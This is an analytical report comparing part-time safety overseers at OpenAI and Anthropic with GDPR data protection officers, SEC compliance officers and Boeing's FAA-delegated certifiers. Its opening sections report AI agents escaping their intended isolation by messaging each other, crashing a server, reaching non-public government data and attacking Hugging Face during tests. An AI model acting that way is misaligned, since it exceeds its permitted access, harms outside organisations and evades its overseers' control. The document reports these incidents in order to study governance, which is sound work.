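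The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure could reflect careful record-keeping as well as poor control, since a company that didn't monitor its agents would have no cases to report. The timing is harder to excuse, because some of the known incidents came before the merger, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, so OpenAI had earlier chances to learn that the barriers were weak.

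The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Internal messages would be far more useful for judging how safety staff fared, since they would record who raised a concern and what happened next. The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to produce some of them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. His point about the rest of the industry is fair, since Anthropic's models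 also broke into outside organisations during tests. His response is weaker on the specific claim that OpenAI departed from its own policies.

Only one report of the complaint, Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control*, says that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. The accusation deserves little weight, because the Russian site is a weak source for an American court case and neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press mentions it in its article. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Some staff were evidently willing to speak publicly, but that does not establish whether anyone inside OpenAI who heard them could have halted the July tests.

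## Part-time overseers above management at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above their executives whose members mostly have careers elsewhere. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of four directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees elect some of the company's directors.

These overseers are dual-hatted almost by design. Someone who doesn't depend on the company for a salary needs another source of income, and people eminent enough for the job tend to be busy. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, heads a university department. The first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, in 2023, included the chief executives of RAND, Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. They have less role conflict than a research executive who also runs safety, but they have few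 hours for the work and rely on management for information.

### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board. Its members included several senior staff and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee within months, and SecurityWeek reports that observers saw his departure as giving it more independence.

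That September OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board under Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. According to Peters in The Verge, the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

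The committee's powers became harder to withdraw in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI made 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can insist on safeguards or stop a release altogether, including in cases "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Delaware's parallel agreement, announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), has a matching clause.

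Kolter's committee can therefore hold back a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. Its authority to stop a model is clearer than that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, which depends on how one interprets a joint approval.

The committee's authority before a release is less clear. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, including those in model development. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has neither published the contract nor explained which actions it covers. If it covers decisions to run tests, the committee might have been able to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which it could not have done with only a power over releases.

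The memorandum also states that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but requires only advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to that authority. An expert told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify the agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing.

### Ties to the company

The agreements address role conflict more directly than most companies do. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board but may attend its meetings.

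The other three members do sit on it. They can vote for a business plan that relies on a new model, then have to judge the model's safety as if the plan did not exist. OpenAI has promised annual training on these separate duties, given by its chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help directors recognise the conflict, but they would still be judging a model after approving a plan that relies on it.

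In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also served on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. The two new directors it appointed in July joined both boards. Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's ties are the most relevant here because Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer and could benefit from getting new models sooner.

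Even Kolter serves a charity whose assets are mostly OpenAI stock. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the nonprofit's stake in the company at about 26%, a holding then worth $130 billion. A delay that hurt the share price would leave the charity with less to give away. This is a milder conflict than a personal bonus would create, and a director may feel it less, but the committee, though independent of management, is still not independent of OpenAI's commercial success.

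Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, nevertheless called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

### Two formal delays

In an interview in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also led to delays. He said there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

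Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a part-time overseer at an AI developer has used a stop authority. OpenAI had previously said only that the authority existed. But Kolter named no models, dates or reasons in the published testimony, so the delays could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing table to a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

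The informal delays may be better evidence of how such a body can be effective. A busy professor can ask for a missing test result in ten minutes, and the company's full-time staff then have to produce it. Asking good questions is a sensible use of limited time, provided the papers contain enough information to prompt them.

The committee's part, if any, in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is not public.

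### What the committee could have known in June

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show how much an overseer depends on other people to judge what matters. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, the company's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May, the day Kolter testified. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Staff noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.

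On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about any of this. Under the California memorandum, Kolter receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else about safety that management shares with that board. What he learns under it therefore depends on what others decide to send to the board. If staff consider an incident minor, it may never reach the board, and seeing the board's papers would not alert him to it.

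Another, more generous clause entitles the nonprofit to access the company's employees, research and models free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them. The committee could probably use this clause to question the responders or read the incident log, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

A committee of full-time directors could also have missed the signs, since the people handling the incidents misjudged them. A better remedy might have been for the committee to employ someone to read every incident report, who could have connected the finding of 27 June with the crash a week later. After the attack, OpenAI did give the committee oversight of the investigation, which is useful work for people who meet occasionally but takes place after the harm has occurred.

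### What Anthropic's Trust appoints and what it learns

Anthropic's Trust is less directly involved with individual models. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explains that this form permits directors to balance the public interest against shareholders' returns but does not make them accountable to the public, and it created the Trust to address this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special class of shares lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

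Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent than OpenAI's committee. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors after consulting the company, according to its announcement of a new trustee. They select directors and advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI. The original design also entitles them to advance notice of certain major board actions.

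They learn about models through the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under an earlier version, they received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic went ahead with it. Under version 3.0, they usually receive the Risk Report only after management has decided, when their advice is less useful. Their approval of decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk is the closest they come to having the power to stop one.

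The trustees therefore have to exert most of their influence through the directors they choose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gave a qualified answer ("Kinda") to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority.

The directors also have other jobs. Jay Kreps, an earlier appointee who has since left, was chief executive of the software company Confluent. Part-time trustees therefore choose part-time directors to oversee full-time executives, and both groups get their information mainly from those executives. If both rely on the same briefing papers, the second layer of oversight adds less than it seems to.

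The Trust's only publicly known actions are appointments. There is no public case in which the trustees delayed a model, changed a safeguard or refused an approval. They may have influenced decisions through private advice, but outsiders cannot credit them for it without knowing what they advised.

### The Trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic kept the Trust in the registration statement for its November 2026 listing, which set out the Trust's powers in more detail. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the Trust cannot do so directly. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the board oversees the chief executive. The Trust's share carries no economic rights, so the trustees neither gain nor lose when the stock price moves.

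The Trust needs a board committee's consent to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's account of the filing, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person.

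If the trustees concluded that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was ignoring a serious danger, they could replace their three directors with people determined to remove him. If the three directors the founders helped elect supported him, the vote would be tied three to three, and the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not replace that director without the nominating committee's agreement. They can therefore count on their majority in an ordinary disagreement but not in a fight with the founders, which is mainly what such a safeguard is for.

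The Trust can also be bypassed. According to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune reported on in June, months before the listing, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. These employees may therefore be more sympathetic to the Trust's purpose than outside investors would be, although they are also the founders' colleagues.

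The listing therefore protects the Trust from ordinary shareholders much better than from the founders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but even then he sees it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. For now it seems best placed to stop Anthropic's board from gradually becoming purely commercial over many years, but it is poorly placed to catch a bad release in the near term.

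### Hours and staff

The California memorandum sets no minimum hours, number of meetings or rate of pay for the Safety and Security Committee. It does specify that the attorney general meets twice a year with members of a different nonprofit committee and quarterly with senior company staff. It is unclear how many hours Kolter or Anthropic's trustees give to the work, or what they receive for it.

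Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that his committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". These range from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. At the trial he said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. If each works 40 hours a week, they work 8,000 hours in total. If the four committee members each spent five hours a week on oversight, they would have 20 hours between them, or one hour for every 400 hours of safety work.

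The committee can check only a sample of those 8,000 hours, though much of that work is routine and no board checks everything. Without assistants, management largely chooses the sample. Three full-time assistants would raise the committee's weekly total from 20 hours to 140 and let its members choose for themselves what to examine.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, and the company does employ the safety researchers. But Taylor also chairs a body that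 can halt releases, and he might have been expected to mention that.

OpenAI's safety framework may be a small example of what happens when an oversight committee has too few staff. The company had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the published text dated from April 2025. It did not reflect the restructuring or the committee's power to halt a release that met the risk thresholds, so an employee who consulted it would not have learned of that power. The company was primarily responsible for the lapse, but a committee with its own staff could easily have caught it.

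The nonprofit already has the means to fix its staff shortage. Under the memorandum, its board has the final word if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what staff the nonprofit reasonably needs. But nearly everyone making that decision would also sit on the company's board. The same question about overlapping roles will arise elsewhere, because the White House Accord of September 2026 also relies on a board committee.

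### Whether the overseers should serve full time

Critics of Anthropic's Trust argue that governing the company should be the trustees' main job. They think the usual board routine of a few meetings a year and papers from management suits ordinary companies, but that a developer of potentially catastrophic technology needs much closer supervision. They want at least one trustee with technical expertise to work full time and spend many hours talking to employees and outside experts. They also suggest that the Trust employ an alignment researcher who holds no Anthropic shares and whom Anthropic cannot fire.

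Defenders reply that the Trust exists to choose good directors and replace them if Anthropic abandons its mission, not to manage the company, so its work doesn't take 40 hours a week. They add that outsiders often misread normal board practice. An empty seat, for example, may mean only that the preferred candidate needs a few months to sell shares in a competitor. The argument for part-time trustees has some merit, because a trustee who spent every day at Anthropic would soon help make its decisions and would then be judging their own work.

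Full-time service could also weaken the independence that part-time service provides. A professor who loses a seat on OpenAI's committee still has a university job, but a full-time trustee who loses a seat would lose their main income. The trustee might also come to see the company as its employees do.

But the defenders' reply justifies having part-time trustees better than it justifies leaving them without staff. Even a backstop has to know when to act, and the trustees cannot tell whether Anthropic is abandoning its mission if all their evidence comes from Anthropic. Part-time overseers with a few full-time investigators of their own would keep most of their independence and gain most of the working time that full-time overseers would have. OpenAI's nonprofit could easily pay for investigators. The Trust would find it harder because its Anthropic stock has no economic rights and so earns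 it nothing. If Anthropic provided the money, it would have to guarantee that it could not cut off the funding after an unwelcome report.

Giving overseers more hours would not guarantee that people obey them in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman but lacked the staff's support. For this reason, some of the Trust's critics want Amodei to tell his staff in advance that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not do so on his behalf.

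## Data protection and compliance officers who hold second jobs

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how to combine safety duties with other jobs, whereas European law sets rules for data protection officers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint such an officer, who advises them on the law and checks that they follow it. The officer may hold another job if the two do not conflict. Regulators have fined companies for breaking this rule, and in 2023 they surveyed thousands of organisations and officers about how the role works.

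AI developers that operate in Europe are also subject to the GDPR, although its rules on data protection officers concern personal data and not the wider dangers of AI models. The rules are still worth studying because regulators and courts have had to decide which second jobs are acceptable, and because so many organisations have such an officer. More than 700,000 organisations had registered one by 2023, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators.

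### What the law gives the officer

Article 37 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a data protection officer at every public authority, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. A private organisation needs one if its core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or handling large amounts of especially sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection. They can be an employee or an outside contractor, and can serve several organisations at once.

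Under Article 39, the officer's tasks include advising the organisation and its staff, monitoring compliance, cooperating with the regulator, and advising on impact assessments, which examine the risks that a planned use of data would create for people. None of these tasks includes the power to forbid anything. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a legal guide, explains that the officer is not responsible for data protection. The organisation keeps that responsibility and may overrule the officer, so the role lacks the authority to stop releases that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

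The officer's protections are much stronger than those a privacy champion in a product team can usually count on. Article 38, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 38 GDPR Position of the data protection officer*, requires the organisation to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue, and to provide the resources the tasks need and access to the data and the operations that use it. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to perform the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. These rights correspond to most of the six tests of a role with substance.

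The protections in Article 38 of the GDPR are harder to apply when a data protection officer has a second job. Suppose the officer spends three days a week as a company lawyer. The head of the legal department may give the officer instructions on those three days but not on the other two, and still writes the annual appraisal. If the officer objects to a project that the head supports and then receives a poor appraisal for the legal work, it would be difficult to prove that the appraisal was a penalty for the objection. Article 38 also sets no minimum number of hours, so the organisation has to decide how much time the role needs and can easily conclude that it needs little.

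### The X-FAB test

The leading judgment on second jobs concerns an employee of the German company X-FAB Dresden, identified in court papers as FC. He chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. In June 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him as their data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia, and again as a precaution in May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. FC sued to keep the role and won in two courts. X-FAB then appealed to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the GDPR.

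In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that there is no "fundamental incompatibility" between being a data protection officer and having other duties in the same organisation. But the officer cannot take on duties that could impair the role. In particular, the other job must not lead the officer to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", which lawyers usually call the purposes and means. The purpose is why an organisation uses the data, for example to choose which advertisements a customer sees. The means are how it does so, including which data it collects and how long it keeps them. The officer has to review these decisions independently, and cannot do that after making them.

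National courts apply the test case by case, considering all the relevant circumstances, especially the organisation's structure and internal policies. The CJEU therefore left it to the German court to decide whether chairing a works council creates a conflict. A job title alone doesn't settle the matter, because one head of security may choose which employee data to collect while another only carries out a colleague's plan.

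The test mainly concerns decisions about data, while the role conflict that economists worry about comes from rewards. A department head on a fixed salary with no bonus fails the test if their duties as data protection officer include reviewing their own department's use of data. A salesperson on commission who has no say over data might pass the test's central criterion, despite an obvious reason not to object to a profitable use of customers' records. The test's broader language about duties that could impair the officer's role may cover the salesperson, but the CJEU did not discuss pay. A company that borrowed the test for a safety officer would therefore also need a rule about bonuses and shares.

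The judgment also limits the protection from dismissal. German law required just cause to remove an officer, even for reasons unrelated to data protection. The CJEU accepted that a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, but not so strongly that an employer must keep one who is unqualified, neglects their duties or has a conflict of interests. The protection exists to let officers work independently, which an officer with a conflict cannot do. An employer might abuse this limit by giving a troublesome officer a conflicting second job and then citing the conflict as grounds for removal. That does not appear to have happened at X-FAB, since the companies acted at a regulator's request.

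### The Proximus and Berlin fines

Regulators applied much the same idea before the X-FAB judgment, using guidelines from 2017. On 28 April 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus, the country's largest telecommunications operator, €50,000. *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that the company's data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance.

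The first step in applying the test is to establish what the officer decides in the other jobs. *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO’s conflicting functions* (2020), by another law firm, AKD, reports that the authority considered each of the three departments separately and concluded that being responsible for any of them conflicted with the role of data protection officer. The head of an internal audit department, for instance, decides whether and how to go through employees' emails when the department suspects fraud. The second step is to ask who must check that decision. At Proximus, the head of the department was also the data protection officer who had to check it.

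All three departments are control functions with nothing to sell. Many companies would consider such a department the natural place for a data protection officer, and a director of compliance has the rank and knowledge to do the job well. The Belgian authority objected because control functions also use personal data, and nobody independent was reviewing how these three departments used it. The decision is therefore evidence that combining two oversight jobs is not always safe.

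The authority's inspectors came across the officer's conflicting posts while investigating a data breach that Proximus had reported, according to De Bandt's *The Belgian DPA imposes a fine of EUR 50,000 on Proximus*. The authority did not consider the breach a violation. The case is good evidence of how a regulator judges a combination of roles, but it does not show that the officer's other jobs had harmed any customer.

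In September 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an e-commerce group €525,000, according to the authority's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022). The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two service companies in the same group, which processed personal data for the subsidiary while providing customer service and carrying out orders. He had to check that this processing was lawful while also making decisions about it as managing director.

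The officer's other jobs were at different companies, so an organisation chart of the subsidiary alone would not have shown the problem. The Berlin DPA therefore advised businesses to check for duplicate roles across the whole group. It had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and found on a second inspection in 2022 that nothing had changed. It set a larger fine because the subsidiary had deliberately delayed for almost a year, but reduced the amount because the company cooperated and ended the violation during the proceedings. The fine was not yet legally binding when the authority announced it.

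Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* describes a smaller, more straightforward case. A diagnostic laboratory with about 200 employees made its managing director the data protection officer in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Austrian authority fined it €5,000. A managing director decides why and how a company uses data almost by definition, and "reporting directly to the highest level of management" means little if the officer is that level. Any safety officer whose only superior is the chief executive faces the same difficulty.

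These sums are small compared with the maximum fine, which is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Berlin fine of €525,000 was at most about 5% of the maximum, but it made up 73% of the €716,575 in fines that the authority issued in the period covered by DataGuidance's summary of its annual report. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice a fine of that size, but it might mind a regulator publicly describing its oversight as a person monitoring himself.

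Conflict cases are only part of the enforcement record. The EDPB reports that ten of the participating authorities had taken action under the rules about officers before the 2023 survey. Belgium had issued eight decisions by August 2023, including a second one on conflicting tasks that June. Italy issued 11 in 2021 and 2022, on subjects including conflicts, missing officers and unpublished contact details. France ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer. A regulator can easily spot a missing officer from a register, but to find a conflict it has to learn what other work the officer does.

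Some data protection officers are taking on extra roles under newer digital laws, which may create new conflicts of interest. The EDPB wants to develop its guidelines further because of these roles, and it mentions the EU's AI Act among the subjects that officers have to study. An officer who only advises on an AI system probably has no conflict, but one who also helps choose the personal data used to train it would come close to having one under X-FAB.

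### Hours, resources and second jobs in the 2023 survey

In the EDPB's 2023 coordinated action, 25 authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, a response rate of 28%. Organisations sent 15,108 of the replies and officers sent 2,382. Some authorities chose a few organisations for formal investigation, while others sent anonymous questionnaires to everyone on a register.

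The EDPB calculated most of its results as averages or medians of the national percentages. Each country's percentage counts equally in these figures, even though one authority processed 10 answers and another 10,257, so they describe a typical national result rather than the typical European officer.

In the median country, 46% of the officers worked full time in the role. On a separate question about the share of a full-time officer's working hours that could go to data protection, 17% of officers chose 10% or less, which is at most four hours of a 40-hour week. "Full-time" in that question therefore apparently meant employed full time, not working full time in the role. About a third of officers served more than one organisation, and several regulators worried that outside contractors had too many clients. A contractor with 50 clients and a 40-hour week has 48 minutes a week for each.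 The EDPB recommends that organisations check how many clients a contractor has before hiring one.

Many of the second jobs came close to a conflict of interest. In seven countries more than 20% of respondents said the officer belonged to top management, and in the median country 17% said the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data. Another 33% said the officer drafted and carried out impact assessments, which the guidelines assign to the organisation so that the officer can judge the result. Up to 15 authorities saw likely conflicts or other risks to independence. A regulator would want to examine these situations, but they are not proven breaches.

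The EDPB also published separate averages for organisations and officers, and the officers were generally less positive:

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer can give 91–100% of working hours to the role | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| The officer also has a management role | 8.1% | 18.9% |
| The officer also has a legal or compliance role | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
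| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The organisation consults the officer on data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |

The two groups mostly came from different countries and organisations, so the gaps don't prove that employers exaggerated. The gaps also shrink when the top two answers are combined. About 54% of organisations and 52% of officers said that consultation happened at least three-quarters of the time. Still, an employer describing its own compliance to a regulator has a reason to overstate it, as the EDPB acknowledges.

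Results on other questions were mixed. In the median country, 14% of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year, and in four countries at least 30% of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management at all. An officer who reports once a year may have to wait most of a year to raise a problem, unless there is another route. Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country said that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. These low figures are reassuring, but most of the replies came from employers, and the figures could also mean that some officers never object.

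In the median country, only about 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Recording them takes little effort and is useful when the officer has no veto. A manager who has to write down why a warning was wrong may think about it longer, and an investigator can later see what the officer said.

The EDPB called the results of its survey, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), "encouraging" in a press release. Most officers said they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and sufficient means, but the EDPB added that too many still did not. The data support both conclusions. The law has given many officers a recognisable role with real access to information, but many organisations have filled the post without providing what the job requires.

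### Compliance officers at US investment advisers

American financial regulators have seen a similar problem with time. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires investment advisers (firms that manage or advise on other people's investments) to have written compliance policies and a chief compliance officer, who may also do other work. On 19 November 2020, the SEC's examination staff issued an alert about common failures to follow the rule. In some cases, compliance officers had many other professional responsibilities and did not seem to devote enough time to compliance.

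Resources were one of six areas of weakness covered in the alert. Greenberg Traurig's *OCIE Issues Risk Alert Regarding Advisers Act Compliance Rule* (2020) reports that examiners also saw firms devote too little technology, staff and training to compliance. Giving the officer more hours would not fully solve that. An officer who moves from one day a week to five but has no system for reviewing trades will still miss most of them.

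The SEC staff objected that compliance officers with other duties neglected their compliance work, whereas the Belgian and Berlin regulators objected to officers reviewing their own work. A compliance officer who also manages the firm's office leases may have no conflict of interest but still be too busy to do the job. An AI developer that appointed its head of research as safety officer could have both problems.

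Examiners can read a firm's files and question its staff, so their observations are in some ways better evidence than a questionnaire the firm completes itself. But an alert lists problems without estimating how common they are. The SEC's examination office carried out 2,950 examinations in its 2020 financial year, according to Greenberg Traurig, but that total covers all its work, so it does not show how many firms had an overstretched compliance officer. The alert also does not show that those firms' clients lost more money than clients of firms with a full-time officer.

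### Whether part-time officers do worse

The European survey cannot resolve this question either, because it recorded working conditions, not harm to the people whose data the organisations held. It also did not cover the organisation's size or the kind of data it processed. Large organisations are more likely to afford a full-time officer, but they also hold more data and attract more attackers. A simple comparison could therefore show more breaches at organisations with full-time officers even if those officers prevented many others.

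Differences between sectors complicate the comparison further. Where regulators surveyed only private organisations, 91% of respondents on average considered the officer's resources sufficient, against 66% where they surveyed only public bodies. Public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. If officers in town halls performed worse than officers in banks, their second jobs might be the cause, but so might the lack of a deputy, older computer systems or lower pay.

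Reported breaches are also a poor measure because an officer with more time finds more of them, and OpenAI's count of lost control has the same problem. A better study would follow similar organisations before and after they moved from a part-time to a full-time officer, and record how often the officer's advice changed a project and how long known problems went unfixed. Regulators are well placed to run this study because organisations already have to give them contact details for their officers.

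For now, the case for a full-time officer rests on the judgement of regulators. The EDPB believes that providing sufficient resources is "significantly easier with a dedicated, full-time DPO", supported by a team and a deputy where appropriate. Regulators see many organisations and have no stake in any one of them, so their view deserves considerable weight. However, they do not pay the extra salaries, and a small charity with one mailing list may reasonably decide that a careful part-time officer is enough.

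## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Unlike data protection officers in Europe, who can advise their employers but cannot forbid anything, some employees of American aircraft manufacturers decide on the government's behalf whether their employer's aircraft comply with the law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates this work to manufacturers through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays and manages the employees in its ODA unit, but they represent the FAA when they do delegated work.

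Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress and the FAA to closely examine the use of Boeing employees to certify aircraft. As a result, Boeing's certification unit is much better documented than the safety staff of any AI developer. The record includes surveys in which unit members reported whether anyone had pressured them.

### How a Boeing employee comes to act for the FAA

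Congress first allowed this kind of delegation in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule change extended it to whole organisations, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel. The FAA grants the authorisation to the company, and Boeing has held its authorisation since 2009. Boeing has to find, train and keep qualified people for the unit that does the delegated work, which had more than 1,000 members when the panel reviewed it. Some members inspect parts and finished aircraft, while others approve designs, witness tests or do administrative work.

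FAA rules require Boeing to give these employees enough authority to do their certification work, and to make sure that their other duties and interference from colleagues don't affect it. While performing a function the FAA has delegated to them, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.

The central task is a finding of compliance. If Boeing redesigns a bracket that holds part of a wing, for example, its design engineers gather the calculations and test results that they believe show the bracket meets the relevant regulation. A unit member examines this evidence and decides whether it does. The FAA supervises and audits the group that makes these decisions, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. A member may also issue an airworthiness certificate for a finished aircraft, which confirms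 that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

A unit member can hold up a design by withholding a finding, or an aircraft by withholding a certificate. The unit therefore easily passes the test of stop authority, one of the six tests of whether a role has substance. Its problems have mostly been with reporting lines and retaliation.

### Pressure from schedules, managers and appraisals

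Boeing has the most to lose from a refusal to certify an aircraft when a customer is waiting for it. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

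Colleagues can apply pressure without giving an order. One employee told the FAA in 2021 that pressure came "all the time from design engineering" (Bloomberg, 2021). Another had to sit down with a manager and explain why they could not approve something, according to WTTW News' *US Examining Boeing's Treatment of Safety-Related Employees* (2021). A manager may have good reasons to ask for an explanation, and some of these conversations were probably ordinary technical arguments, but they are harder to treat that way when the manager also influences the engineer's pay.

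The 2024 panel found that an engineer's company supervisor controlled the engineer's pay and career path, and also took part in the annual audit of how well the engineer performed delegated work. The panel identified salary decisions and the ranking of staff for furlough (temporary layoff) as possible means of retaliation. An engineer who refused to approve a design could therefore have reason to worry that the refusal would affect a pay or furlough decision months later, even if nobody had mentioned it since.

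Some members had to judge work they had helped to produce. Boeing acknowledged in survey material from 2016, quoted by The Wall Street Journal, that "conflict can occur" when employees have to develop a technical proposal and then approve it. The Belgian regulator objected to much the same thing at Proximus. Employees who answered the survey also named high workload as a source of pressure. A refusal usually takes more time to justify than an approval, so a heavy workload probably pushes members toward approval, as a tight schedule does.

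### What the representatives knew about the 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both MAX crashes, could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In 2015 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acts for the FAA, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to that sensor failing. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on it, as Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* recounts. Business Jet Traveler reported that a representative also raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not make adequate design changes.

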